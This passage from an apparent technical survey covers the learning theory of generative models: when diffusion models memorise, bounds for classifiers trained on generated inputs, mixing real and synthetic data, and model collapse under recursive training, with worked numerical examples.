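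That score, FID, compares the means and covariances of image features between generated and real images, and lower values are better. While the networks copied training images, FID fell as n grew, because more copies cover more of the distribution. Just after copying stopped, the images were new but blurred and FID rose, then fell again as n grew further. The information measure thus supports convergence of the learned distributions to one another, but it does not show that their common limit is P. A low FID does not show this either, since a generator that only copies can achieve one.

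### Training time before memorisation

The networks used in diffusion models are large enough to memorise small training sets, so the length of training matters. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained a network with 4 million weights on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale faces. It produced good images after about 100,000 steps, whatever the sample size. It began to copy training images only after about 300 steps per image in the training set, or roughly 300,000 steps for 1,024 images and 10 million for 32,768. Between these two times, the generated images were good and new, but with fewer than about 330 training images there is no such interval.

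Bonnaire and colleagues found that the time before a network memorises its training images grows in proportion to the sample size n, even when every training step uses the whole sample. Since the network then sees each image equally often whatever n is, the delay cannot be due only to larger samples repeating each image less often. They attribute it to networks learning smooth functions first. The empirically optimal score consists of a smooth part close to the true score and a rapidly varying part that depends on the sample, and the second part takes longer to learn when the sample is larger. Wider networks learned both parts sooner. Above some sample size that depends on the network, the network cannot represent the empirically optimal score well enough to memorise the sample, however long it trains.

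The experiments on faces measured image quality, copying, and training and test loss, so they do not show how close the denoiser was to f\*. Bonnaire and colleagues could calculate the distance to the true score for normally distributed data and a network in which only the last layer is trained. After the first stage of training, the mean squared distance fell roughly as the square root of d/n. In this setting, the learned function approaches the population risk minimiser as the sample grows, provided training stops before the function reaches the ERM.

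Marion and Wu confirmed the linear growth on CIFAR10, with samples of 2,048 to 16,384 images. FID and a version of the Wasserstein distance gave almost the same values against training images as against test images, even as the generator shifted from producing new images to copying training images. Both sets come from P and are close to each other under these measures, so a generator close to one is close to the other. Marion and Wu consider it largely settled that large diffusion models rarely copy because developers stop training long before memorisation would begin. They think the main open question is what the networks learn before that point.

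## Training on generated inputs, 2010 to 2026

Developers who lack real examples can train a classifier on the output of a generative model. Let P be the distribution of real inputs and Q the distribution of generated inputs. The convergence theorems show that as the generated sample grows, the ERM's population risk under Q approaches the smallest in the class. They do not show the same for the risk under P, which is the risk users want to be small.

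Most of the theory assumes that generated data differ from real data only in the distribution of inputs. A generated image of a bear then has the same label as an identical real image, or the same label probabilities if labels are noisy. Learning theorists call this assumption covariate shift. R_P(f) and R_Q(f) denote the probability that a classifier f errs on a fresh real example and on a fresh generated example, respectively.

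### Bounds for a change of distribution

The problem of training on one distribution and predicting on another predates image generators. A spam filter trained on some users' email, for instance, has to work for a new user who receives different messages. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009; in print 2010) gives the standard bounds for this problem.

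Under covariate shift, R_P(f) exceeds R_Q(f) by at most the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If P is uniform on [0,1/2] and Q is uniform on [0,1], this distance is 1/2, because an input below 1/2 has probability 1 under P and 1/2 under Q. The bound therefore allows a classifier with no errors under Q to err on up to half of the real inputs, although it errs on none. No one can estimate the distance accurately from finite samples if the distributions are arbitrary.

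Ben-David and colleagues therefore compare P and Q only on events that matter to the hypothesis class, namely those where two of its models disagree. Let D be the largest difference between P(f ≠ g) and Q(f ≠ g) over all pairs of models f and g, and let λ be the smallest value of R_P(h) + R_Q(h) for any one model h. Then every model in the class satisfies

R_P(f) ≤ R_Q(f) + D + λ.

The proof uses the h that attains λ. On a real input, f can err only if h errs or the two disagree, so R_P(f) ≤ R_P(h) + P(f ≠ h). The last term is at most Q(f ≠ h) + D. On a generated input, f and h can disagree only if one of them errs, so Q(f ≠ h) ≤ R_Q(f) + R_Q(h).

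Unlabelled samples are enough to estimate D when the class has finite VC dimension. For threshold classifiers, with 100,000 inputs from each distribution, the allowance for sampling error is 0.07 at 95% confidence. But λ depends on the labels of real inputs, so a user without those labels has to assume λ is small.

D can be much smaller than the total variation distance, as two interleaved grids show. Let the real inputs be uniform on the 1,000 points 0, 0.001, …, 0.999, and the generated inputs uniform on the points 0.0005, 0.0015, …, 0.9995. The grids share no points, so the total variation distance takes its maximum value, 1. But two threshold classifiers disagree on an interval, and the numbers of real and generated points in any interval differ by at most one, so D is 0.001. If the true labels follow a threshold, λ is 0, and a threshold classifier that is correct on every generated point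 misclassifies at most one of the 1,000 real points. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) stresses that bounds of this kind do not rely on common support.

### Why shared labels are not enough

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that assuming covariate shift is not enough to guarantee successful learning. The two input distributions must also be similar, and one model in the class must do well on both. If either condition is missing, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed without labelled real examples.

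Two threshold examples show why. Suppose every point of the real grid has label +1 and every point of the generated grid has label −1. Each input has one fixed label, so covariate shift holds, and D is still 0.001. The threshold that is perfect on the generated grid misclassifies every real input. No threshold does well on both grids, and λ is 1. For the other condition, let the generated inputs be uniform on [0,1/2], the real ones uniform on [1/2,1], and the true threshold somewhere in [1/2,1]. The true threshold classifies everything correctly, but all generated labels are −1, so the learner cannot use them to locate it within [1/2,1]. Whichever threshold the learner picks, the true one may be far enough away that the error is at least 1/2.

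Unlabelled real inputs can help, but the number required may be very large. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* shows that the total sample size must grow without bound as the domain grows. This holds even under strong assumptions about how P and Q are related, and even when a small class contains a perfect classifier for the real task. In some settings, most of the examples can be unlabelled real inputs, and the labelled sample can stay at the usual size for the VC dimension.

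### When the generator covers every real input

Odunlami and colleagues study these questions for generated data. Their inputs and parameters lie in compact sets, and the model's score is continuous in the parameters and lies between −B and B. The labels are 0 and 1. A sigmoid function turns the score into a probability of label 1, and training minimises the log loss on independent examples from Q. They measure success by the excess error over the Bayes classifier, which outputs the more probable label at every input and need not belong to the model class.

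In the first case, P = Q, the excess error is at most √(2K), where K is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true label probabilities to the learned ones. K is the sum of an approximation error, which does not depend on the sample size, and the excess risk of the ERM under log loss. The basic inequality and Dudley's bound limit this excess risk to order 1/√n, so the bound on the excess error falls like n^(−1/4) when the approximation error is zero. The constants are large. For B = 5 and 95% confidence, reducing the bound to 0.1 takes about 37 million examples, even before including the terms for the size of the class.

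This proof needs bounded scores, a compact parameter set and a finite value of Dudley's integral. Odunlami and colleagues use the compactness of the input domain only to check the last condition for ReLU networks of depth L with weights between −W and W. Changing a weight in the first layer by τ changes the weighted sum by τ times the input, which could be arbitrarily large if inputs are unbounded. On a compact domain, changing all weights by at most τ changes the output by at most L·(CW)^(L+1)·τ, where C depends on the number of input coordinates and the largest value they can take. A fine enough grid of weights therefore gives a finite cover of the class, and the integral is at most a constant times L·√(ln W).

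Now let P differ from Q but be absolutely continuous with respect to it, so that P has a density ratio w(x), the factor by which x is more likely under P than under Q. If w never exceeds M, then

K_P = E_Q[w(X)·k(X)] ≤ M·E_Q[k(X)] = M·K_Q,

where k(x) is the divergence at the input x. The inequality holds because k(x) is never negative. The convergence rate under Q therefore carries over to P with a larger constant. For P uniform on [0,1/2] and Q uniform on [0,1], w is 2 on the lower half and 0 on the upper half. The bound on the excess error rises by a factor of √2. If the approximation error is zero, the bound falls like n^(−1/4), so four times as many generated examples make up for this.

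The factor M also multiplies the approximation error, so the ERM may converge to a poor model for P even though a better one exists. For example, with the same P and Q, suppose the true label is +1 between 0.2 and 0.5 and −1 elsewhere. A threshold at 0.2 makes no errors on real inputs but errs on half of the generated ones. The best threshold under Q is 1, which labels everything below 1 as −1 and errs on only 30% of generated inputs. It errs on 60% of real inputs, which is twice the rate, so the factor M cannot be improved here.

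Importance weighting solves this problem in principle, because losses multiplied by w(x) have expectation R_P under Q. In the example, it would discard all generated inputs above 1/2 and select the threshold 0.2. But users rarely know the density ratio w(x). Ben David and colleagues also show that reweighting is unreliable without further assumptions. For some pairs of tasks that look identical in the training data, it greatly improves the result on one and badly damages it on the other.

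If the density ratio is unbounded but its moment of order s > 1 under Q is finite, Hölder's inequality still gives a bound that falls like n^(−1/(4t)), where t = s/(s − 1). Suppose P is uniform on [0,1] and Q has density 2x, so that the generator rarely produces inputs near 0. The ratio 1/(2x) then has finite moments of every order below 2. If s = 1.5, then t = 3 and the bound falls like n^(−1/12), so halving it takes 4,096 times as many examples, compared with 16 times as many when the ratio is bounded.

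Odunlami and colleagues doubt that anyone can verify absolute continuity for realistic data. GANs turn a small number of random coordinates into an image, so their outputs usually lie on a surface of lower dimension than the real data and miss nearly all of that data. A diffusion model may have a positive density over the whole space of pixel values, but if real images lie exactly on a lower-dimensional surface, as in the strict form of the manifold hypothesis, any distribution with a density gives that surface probability zero.

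### Right on generated inputs, wrong on real ones

Suppose a set M of inputs has positive probability under the real distribution P but probability zero under the generated distribution Q. Generated data then carry no information about the labels in M. Let g be the classifier that outputs the more probable label outside M and the less probable label inside it. Under Q, g has the same error as the Bayes classifier because generated inputs almost never fall in M, but on real inputs in M, g has the highest possible error rate.

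Odunlami and colleagues assume that the hypothesis class contains a model f that disagrees with g with probability at most ε under both P and Q, but it need not contain g itself. The errors of f and g can differ only where the two disagree, so the excess error of f under Q is at most ε, and its error on M is within ε of the worst possible. If P and Q are mutually singular, M can include all the real inputs. With noise-free labels, f then errs on at least a fraction 1 − ε of them.

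Uniform convergence still holds here. A class containing only g and the Bayes classifier has a VC dimension of at most 1, so its empirical risks under Q become accurate after few examples. The two classifiers' empirical risks are also equal for any number of generated examples. The full-support condition in the theorem on convergence uniform over inputs excludes such cases.

The theorem shows that rich classes contain bad models, but not that training finds them. A developer who minimises the risk on generated data will get one of many minimisers, and which one depends on the architecture, the initial weights and the optimiser. The theorem rules out a guarantee for every minimiser, as well as any test that could identify the good ones using generated data alone.

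Many bounds for generated data use the Wasserstein distance between P and Q, but for a rich class, a small distance does not ensure that a classifier with low risk on Q also has low risk on P. In the example with two grids, moving every generated point by 0.0005 turns Q into P, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.0005. With a million points in each grid, it would be 0.0000005. P and Q are mutually singular in both cases. Suppose all true labels are +1 and a classifier outputs +1 where cos(2000πx) is negative and −1 elsewhere. The cosine is −1 at every generated point and 1 at every real one, so the classifier is right on all generated inputs and wrong on all real inputs. This failure occurs even though the domain [0,1] is compact and the cosine is smooth.

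### A limit on the slope

The cosine has to change sign between neighbouring points 0.0005 apart, and its slope reaches 6,283. Odunlami and colleagues recover a guarantee by excluding such steep functions. They assume every score in the class is L-Lipschitz and the true log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of label 1) are L\*-Lipschitz. They also assume the label probabilities are bounded away from 0 and 1.

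Around a generated input x, the score keeps its sign within a distance of |score at x|/L, and the log-odds keep theirs within |log-odds at x|/L\*. If the classifier outputs the more probable label at x, it therefore does so throughout the open ball around x whose radius is the smaller of these distances. Its excess error under P is at most the probability that a real input lies outside all such balls, even if P and Q are mutually singular.

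Suppose that, on the two grids, the score and the log-odds each have an absolute value of at least 1 at every generated point, and that L = L\* = 10. The balls then have radius at least 0.1, and a classifier that is right on the generated points is also right on the real ones. For the cosine, L must be at least 6,283, so the balls have a radius of only 0.00016, which is too small to reach the nearest real point.

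Users cannot calculate this bound because it depends on the true log-odds. It is also loose near the decision boundary, where the log-odds approach zero and the balls shrink. The bound counts real inputs there as full errors even though the two labels are almost equally likely.

A second bound adds to K a multiple of the Wasserstein distance. With L = L\* = 10 and scores and log-odds between −5 and 5, the multiplier is 35. For the grids, this bounds the excess error by √(2 × 35 × 0.0005), or about 0.19, even if K is zero under Q. The first bound can be zero in the same situation. A smaller L reduces the multiplier but can increase the approximation error, because flatter models may fit the true label probabilities badly.

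### Experiments with disks and photographs

To test the absolutely continuous case, Odunlami and colleagues drew real inputs from a ring and generated inputs from a disk that contains it. They trained small networks on each, with 100 random starts, and tested both on real inputs. Error fell at similar rates for both, with real data slightly ahead. At small sample sizes, the results with generated data varied much more, because few of the generated points may fall in the ring. The researchers conclude that developers should plan for many more generated examples than they would need if using real ones.

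Next they started with two identical disks and moved the generated one away in steps. Moving it across the decision boundary gradually removed one class from the training data, and the error on real inputs jumped from near the Bayes error to that of random guessing. At a shift of 0.225, individual runs ranged from one to the other. When they moved the disk along the boundary instead, both classes remained in the data. The median error stayed well below that of random guessing even after the disks had separated completely, although individual runs varied widely. Success thus depended on where the missing inputs lay relative to the boundary, which a developer normally does not know.

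A realistic test used 10,400 ImageNet photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear. A vision-language model captioned each one, and four image generators made pictures from the captions. FLUX.2 [dev], Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each produced a full set, while HunyuanImage 3.0 produced only 1,000 images because it was expensive to run. The resulting 32,200 generated images had nearly the same content as the real ones.

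Two distributions are mutually singular exactly when some classifier can tell them apart without error. A network trained to distinguish real from generated images was very accurate, but not perfect, on these generators. It is therefore plausible but not proven that the supports are mostly separate. If a classifier is right on 99% of real images and 99% of generated ones, P can still be absolutely continuous with respect to Q, but the density ratio must reach at least 99 on some inputs, so the transfer bound would be of little use.

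Odunlami and colleagues then deliberately built a bad classifier by training on generated images with correct labels and real images with reversed labels. Its error rate was up to 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones, so a developer who tested it only on generated images would have thought it excellent. If these rates were exact and the labels noise-free, the density ratio would have to reach at least 198 somewhere. Creating this failure required real images, and they write that such a model would almost certainly never arise in a normal training run.

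Ordinary training gave much better results. Across 90 networks of different architectures, from 14 families, trained only on generated images, the errors on generated and real test images were strongly correlated for each generator, with r² as high as 0.92 for Qwen-Image. Since the supports of the real and generated distributions seem to be mostly separate, the data alone cannot explain this, and the networks must be biased towards functions that treat real and generated images alike. Nobody has yet explained why. Correlated errors also need not be equal, so a developer still needs real images to measure the error on them.

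### When the input distribution does not matter

Strong correlation is enough for the more modest purpose of choosing between models. Xu, Sun and Cheng (2023), in *Utility Theory of Synthetic Data Generation*, give a condition under which training on generated data still identifies the better model class. Suppose the best model in one class has a 5% error on real data and the best in another has 10%. If training on generated data raises the first error by less than five points, the first class still has the lower error, since no model in the second class can get below 10%. The generated data may therefore be poor as long as the classes differ enough in error.

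The main theorem bounds the real error and allows the generator to get label probabilities wrong too. With unlimited data, training on Q instead of P increases this error by at most the sum of three terms. The first measures the difference between P and Q, but only where the best models in the class disagree with the Bayes classifier for the generated data. The second multiplies the error in the label probabilities by a measure of how badly the class fits. The third counts inputs at which the generator makes the wrong label more probable.

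All three terms vanish if the class contains the Bayes classifier and the generator always makes the right label more probable. Xu and colleagues conclude that the generated inputs can then have any distribution. In one version of their example, 90% of real inputs and 10% of generated inputs are positive, and the label matches the input's sign 80% of the time. Training on either distribution gives the same classifier, with an error of 20%.

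This appears to contradict the theorem of Odunlami and colleagues, which also covers classes that contain the Bayes classifier. The difference is that the conclusion relies on the minimiser under Q being unique, which is reasonable in the example, where both distributions cover the whole interval, but not in general. Let P be uniform on [0,1], Q uniform on [0,1/2], and the true threshold 0.75. Every threshold from 0.5 upwards has zero error under Q, but the threshold 0.5 misclassifies a quarter of the real inputs. If the class contains the Bayes classifier, the shape of Q does not matter as long as Q covers the real inputs.

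Xu and colleagues also bound the increase in risk from training on generated inputs for the worst possible class. The bound contains twice the total variation distance, so it is useless for mutually singular distributions, consistent with the negative theorem. They show that this distance can shrink as a GAN gets more real data if the inputs lie in a cube, P has a smooth density and the generator can represent P exactly. Data on a thin surface have no such density, so this result does not cover them. For ten coordinates and a density with two square-integrable derivatives, the rate is n^(−1/7), up to logarithmic factors.

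### Mixing real and generated inputs

Developers who have some real examples can train on both kinds. Ben-David and colleagues minimise a weighted average of the two empirical risks, with weight α on the real one. If s/√n bounds the largest gap Δ for n examples from a single distribution, the excess risk under P is at most about

2s·√(α²/n_P + (1 − α)²/n_Q) + 2(1 − α)(D + λ),

where n_P and n_Q are the numbers of real and generated examples. More weight on real data reduces the second term, but it makes the first one larger when real examples are scarce. In an experiment on classifying the sentiment of reviews and similar texts, intermediate weights did better than using one source alone or weighting all examples equally.

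With a generator, the developer can make n_Q as large as they like, and the bound becomes 2αs/√n_P + 2(1 − α)(D + λ). This is linear in α, so it is minimised at α = 0 or α = 1. For s = 2 and D + λ = 0.1, the minimum is at α = 0 (only generated examples) if there are fewer than 400 real examples, and at α = 1 (only real examples) if there are more. In *Beyond Real Data*, Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025) object that classical bounds always favour one of these extremes, whereas in practice a mixture often works best.

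They use stability instead of uniform convergence. With unlimited generated data, the generated part of the loss is a fixed function of the model, so it acts like the penalty in regularised ERM. Replacing one real example then changes the learned model less. Their bound on the expected real risk has three parts:

- the smallest risk in the class;
- a term proportional to (1 − α) times a Wasserstein distance between P and Q;
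- a stability term multiplied by α, which grows as the weight on generated data shrinks.

The best weight usually lies between 0 and 1. If P = Q, using only generated data is best. The theorem requires Lipschitz models, a smooth and strongly convex loss, a small Wasserstein distance and a small best risk. It can use a Wasserstein distance only because the Lipschitz condition excludes functions like the cosine on the grids. The rate is slow for complicated data. If the real inputs have intrinsic dimension 10, the part of the stability term that depends on the number of real examples shrinks only as n^(−1/6).

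Shidani and colleagues tested this on brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis, using a network that outlines the lesions. They started with 100 real scans and added 25 to 800 generated images. Validation loss fell and then rose as they added generated images, whereas adding more real scans always reduced it. The rise was steeper when the generated images were noisier. However, they had trained the generator on the remaining scans from the same source, a collection of more than 200,000. The generated images therefore carried information from many more patients than the 100 scans did, and a hospital with only 100 scans could not train such a generator.

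The predicted ratio is hard to use because it depends on how the pixel values are scaled. For kernel regression, the best number of generated examples grows roughly as n^(3/4), where n is the number of real examples, so a hundredfold increase in real data requires only about 30 times as many generated examples. Applied to the brain scans, the formula gives a ratio of 1.96 generated images per real one, close to the observed value of 2. But when the pixel values are rescaled to unit variance, a routine step that leaves the images essentially unchanged, it gives 0.12. Shidani and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and recommend between one and two generated images per real one as a rule of thumb.

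Nguyen, Nguyen-Tri and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Improving Generalization of Few-Shot Models with Synthetic Data*, consider tasks with only a few real images per class. They divide the input space into K regions. Within each region that contains real examples, they measure how much the model's outputs differ between real and generated inputs, and how much the outputs vary among inputs of the same kind. If both amounts are small, the risk on real data is close to the risk on generated data. P and Q may be far apart by any standard distance, as long as the model gives similar outputs on both. The classifier trained on reversed labels would fail this test, because it gives opposite outputs for similar real and generated images.

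The proof needs losses to be close whenever outputs are close, which can fail in a region that contains both labels. Smaller regions avoid this, but they increase K. For losses between 0 and 1, the bound includes the sampling term

(1/√n_P + 1/√n_Q)·√(2K·ln 2 + 2·ln(2/δ)),

where 1 − δ is the confidence. With 16 real examples, 10,000 generated ones, eight regions and 95% confidence, this term alone is 1.1, more than the loss can ever be. Unlimited generated data would reduce it only to 1.07, and getting it down to 0.1 would take about 1,850 real examples. Nguyen and colleagues use the bound mainly to design a training method. It adds the differences within regions to the loss, and in their tests it classified images more accurately than earlier methods on several data sets.

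## Training on data labelled or produced by earlier models, 2023 to 2026

The results on generated inputs assume that every input keeps its correct label and that all examples are drawn independently from one distribution. Neither assumption holds when developers collect data from a web that already contains the output of earlier models. Each model then influences the next model's training data, which can include the earlier model's mistakes. ERM still finds the model that best fits the sample, but the distribution the sample is drawn from changes from one model to the next.

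### Training only on the last model's output

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) analysed the extreme case, in which each model trains only on the previous model's output. They call the resulting decline model collapse, a term they introduced in a 2023 preprint. The models first lose rare events, then converge to a distribution that has little in common with the original and often has much less variance.

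Suppose each model gives every token a probability equal to its frequency in a sample of M tokens from the previous model. A token with probability q is missing from the next sample with probability (1 − q)^M, which is about 37% for q = 0.001 and M = 1,000. Once it is missing, every later model gives it probability zero. Eventually only one token remains, though this can take many rounds of generating and training. The probability that two independent draws from the model differ falls on average to 1 − 1/M of its previous value each round, so it halves about every 693 rounds when M = 1,000.

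Normal distributions collapse too. Shumailov and colleagues prove that if each model takes its mean and variance from n draws from the previous one, the variance tends to zero with probability one. The variance estimator is unbiased, so the expected variance stays constant, but only because a few runs with enormous variances offset the shrinkage in nearly all the others. According to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), the logarithm of the variance falls by about 1/n per round on average. With n = 100, a typical variance after 1,000 rounds is exp(−10), or about 0.00005, times the original.

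Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million weights, on Wikipedia articles. This lowered its perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token, from 115 to 34. They then trained successive models, each on text generated by the previous one, which raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, quality fell only slightly. They generated the text by beam search, which looks for highly probable sequences and would under-represent rare text even if the model were perfect. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the sampling error that the theory describes.

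### Keeping the old data

New web pages usually join old ones instead of replacing them, so *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing the training data for each new model with accumulating it. Under accumulation, each model trains on the original data and everything earlier models generated.

Estimating the mean of a normal distribution with known variance σ² shows how much this matters. In round 1, the average m₁ of n real draws has variance σ²/n. In each later round t, the previous model generates n draws from a normal distribution with mean mₜ₋₁ and variance σ². Their average is mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + eₜ, where the errors eₜ are independent with mean zero and variance σ²/n.

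Under replacement, mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + eₜ. The errors add up, and after t rounds the variance is t·σ²/n.

Under accumulation, mₜ is the average of t batches, and the first t − 1 of them have average mₜ₋₁. So

mₜ = [(t − 1)·mₜ₋₁ + mₜ₋₁ + eₜ]/t = mₜ₋₁ + eₜ/t.

Under accumulation, the variance after t rounds is (σ²/n)·(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²), which stays below π²/6 (about 1.645) times its first value. With n = 100 and σ = 1, a hundred rounds raise the variance from 0.01 to 1 under replacement, but only to 0.0163 under accumulation.

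The larger sample is only part of the reason. If the developer discards the old data but has the latest model generate t·n examples in round t, the variance after round t is (σ²/n)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t). After 100 rounds, the variance is 5.2 times its first value, and it continues to grow slowly without limit.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the π²/6 limit for linear regression in which each model supplies new labels for the same inputs. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extended both formulas to a broad family of models that includes logistic regression. In large samples the fitted parameters of these models behave like averages, so the calculation for the mean also applies to them. The theorem covers the limit as n tends to infinity with the number of rounds fixed.

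Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models with 9 to 125 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data came from models. Test loss rose under replacement and stayed level or fell under accumulation. Replacement with ever larger generated data sets also raised the loss, but more slowly, as the calculation predicts. The results for a diffusion model of molecules were similar. In variational autoencoders, which learn to compress and reconstruct images, the error on CelebA faces kept rising slowly even under accumulation, and glasses and other accessories disappeared from the generated faces.

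Gerstgrasser and colleagues say that a sequence of models avoids collapse if its error stays bounded, which is a weaker condition than consistency. If the batch size n is fixed and only the first batch is real data, the estimate of the mean does not converge to the true mean as the number of rounds grows. The first batch alone would give an estimate with variance σ²/n, so in this problem the generated data only make the estimate worse.

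### When part of each batch is real

Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, allow new real data in every round. The first batch is all real. In each later batch a share α, the contamination rate, comes from the previous model and the rest from the true distribution, and the learner cannot tell which examples are which. For any distribution with mean μ and finite variance, the average of the new batch is α·mₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)·μ + eₜ. If mₜ is again the average of all batches, then

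mₜ − μ = [(t − 1 + α)/t]·(mₜ₋₁ − μ) + eₜ/t.

Let v be the variance of eₜ. The variance Vₜ of mₜ follows the recursion

Vₜ = [(t − 1 + α)/t]²·Vₜ₋₁ + v/t²,

whose solution is

Vₜ = v·{1/t² + [Γ(t + α)/Γ(t + 1)]²·Σ [Γ(k + 1)/(k·Γ(k + α))]²}.

The sum runs from k = 1 to t − 1, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For α = 0 the formula gives v/t, the usual variance of an average, and for α = 1 it gives the π²/6 limit.

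Between these extremes, the rate changes at α = 1/2. Round t multiplies an old error by 1 − (1 − α)/t, so the variance due to the first batch falls roughly as t^(−2(1−α)). Recent batches contribute a term of order 1/t. The slower-falling term sets the rate, which is 1/t for α below 1/2 and t^(−2(1−α)) above it. At α = 1/2 the formula gives (ln t)/t, which falls slightly more slowly than the 1/t that Amin and colleagues state.

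The table gives the variance as a multiple of v. If the learner keeps only the latest batch, the recursion is Vₜ = α²Vₜ₋₁ + v.

| Data used for training after round 1 | After 100 rounds | As t grows |
|---|---|---|
| Latest batch, no real data | 100 | grows as t |
| Latest batch, 25% real | 2.3 | stays near 2.3 |
| All batches, no new real data | 1.63 | approaches 1.645 |
| All batches, 25% real | 0.27 | falls as t^(−1/2) |
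| All batches, 50% real | 0.056 | falls as (ln t)/t |
| All batches, 75% real | 0.019 | falls as 1/t |
| All batches, all real | 0.010 | falls as 1/t |

If the learner keeps all the data, any fixed share of real examples makes the ordinary average consistent. But with 25% real data, reducing its variance to a tenth takes about 100 times as many rounds.

Someone who knows α can do much better by removing the previous estimate's influence. They can subtract α·mₜ₋₁ from the new batch's average and divide by 1 − α. The result has mean μ and variance v/(1 − α)², and its error is independent of earlier errors. Averaging these corrected batches with suitable weights gives a variance of order 1/t for every α below 1. With 25% real data, each later batch counts as one sixteenth of a fully real batch, so the variance after 10,000 rounds is 0.0016v, compared with 0.028v for the plain average. Amin and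 colleagues prove that for normal data no weighting of the batches can improve on the order 1/t, and that when α is close to 1, giving extra weight to the first batch is better than weighting all batches equally.

Kanabar and Gastpar (2025), in *Model non-collapse*, find the same discount for distributions over finitely many outcomes. Let batch i have nᵢ examples, of which a known share rᵢ is real on average. Under a condition on the batch sizes, their estimator has an expected squared error of at most 1/Σnᵢrᵢ². If the real examples were marked, the error would be of order 1/Σnᵢrᵢ. The two have the same order when rᵢ stays above a positive constant. When rᵢ tends to zero, the gap can grow without limit, and they prove that no method can close it if rᵢ does not fall too quickly. For example, let batch i contain 1,000·i² examples, of which about 1,000·i are real. After 100 rounds the collection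 has about five million real examples, but the bound is no better than for 100,000 examples known to be real.

*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) proves that, for normal distributions in several dimensions, repeated estimation of the mean and covariance is consistent if the share of real data is fixed above zero or tends to zero slowly enough. The estimated mean converges more slowly when the share is smaller, so real data still matter over any practical number of rounds.

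### Repeated ERM can stall on three points

In classification, ERM may fail to converge even with a steady supply of real labels. Amin and colleagues show this in a setting where all inputs are fresh draws from the true distribution and the true classifier belongs to the hypothesis class. After the first round, each label comes from the previous model with probability α and from the true classifier otherwise, and ERM trains on all the data so far.

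The example uses thresholds on a line and three possible inputs, −1, 0 and +1. With n examples per round, the input 0 has probability 1/n, and the other two are equally likely. The true threshold lies between −1 and 0, so the correct label is −1 for the input −1 and +1 for the other two.

1. With probability at least 1/8, the first sample contains both −1 and +1 but not 0. For n = 100 this probability is 0.366.
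2. The sample doesn't determine the label at 0. Amin and colleagues let ERM choose the threshold halfway between the two observed inputs, which gives 0 the wrong label. They note that any other way of breaking the tie would also fail with some constant probability.
3. From then on, each example at 0 has the model's wrong label with probability α and the correct one with probability 1 − α. At −1 and +1 the model and the truth agree, so all labels there are correct. ERM therefore keeps its mistake at 0 for as long as the wrong labels there outnumber the correct ones.
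4. The lead of the wrong labels is a random walk that moves up with probability α and down with probability 1 − α. It starts with a step up with probability α. For α > 1/2, a walk at 1 ever reaches 0 with probability (1 − α)/α. The lead is therefore positive from the first example at 0 onwards with probability α·[1 − (1 − α)/α] = 2α − 1.

The first sample is independent of the later inputs and of the coin flips that decide who labels them. So with probability at least (2α − 1)/8, every model misclassifies 0 and has population risk 1/n. The expected risk can never fall below

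(2α − 1)/(8n).

For α = 0.75 and n = 100, this floor is 0.5/800 = 0.000625. Using 0.366 instead of 1/8 raises it to 0.0018. In about 18% of runs, every model errs on 1% of inputs forever. If all labels were real, the expected risk after ten rounds would be about 0.0000004.

The domain has only three points, the loss is bounded, and the class has VC dimension 2 because it also contains thresholds with reversed labels. Compactness and uniform convergence can't help, because most of the labels at 0 are wrong and ERM fits them. Amin and colleagues extend the example to linear classifiers in any number of dimensions. Increasing n lowers the error floor, but adding rounds does not.

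For α below 1/2, ERM converges for every class of finite VC dimension. In the worst case, every label supplied by a model is wrong. Where a classifier f disagrees with the true classifier, each real label then gives f one more error than the true classifier, and each model-supplied label gives it at most one fewer. The inputs and the coin flips are independent draws, so the ordinary uniform law applies to this count. The empirical risk of f therefore exceeds that of the true classifier by at least about 1 − 2α times the population risk of f. The ERM's empirical risk cannot exceed the true classifier's, so its population risk tends to zero.

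### Two algorithms that do converge

Amin and colleagues give two algorithms that converge for every α below 1 and every class of finite VC dimension. Unlike ERM, both use information about which model supplied the generated labels.

The first algorithm occasionally releases a classifier that labels inputs at random. In the batch that follows, each label is correct with probability 1 − α/2, whatever the input. This probability is 0.625 for α = 0.75 and above one half for every α < 1, so ERM on these batches alone converges, by a classical result on random label noise. In round t the algorithm releases the random classifier with probability 1/√(n(t + 1)). For n = 100, this happens in about 20 of the first 10,000 rounds, which leaves about 2,000 usable examples out of a million. The expected risk falls as (nt)^(−1/4), up to logarithms and a factor of 1/(1 − α). The drawback is that users sometimes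 receive a useless model. The algorithm also has to record which batches followed a random classifier, but it does not need the value of α.

The second algorithm learns where the previous model is wrong. A label that contradicts the previous model must come from the true classifier, so the contradicting examples are a random sample from the region where the model errs. A label that agrees with the model could have come from either source, so the algorithm treats that example as unlabelled. Methods for learning from positive and unlabelled examples can then find the region, and the algorithm reverses the model's labels there. In the three-point example, a single label of +1 at 0 is enough to reveal the mistake, whereas ERM needs a majority of +1 labels to correct it.

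This algorithm keeps each model for many rounds before updating it, and each update is designed to halve the error. Its expected risk falls as √(d/((1 − α)nt)), up to logarithms, where d is the VC dimension. Choosing how long to keep each model requires knowing α. Amin and colleagues suggest estimating α by releasing a classifier that always outputs 0 and then one that always outputs 1. The share of examples labelled 1 should differ by α between the two batches that follow.

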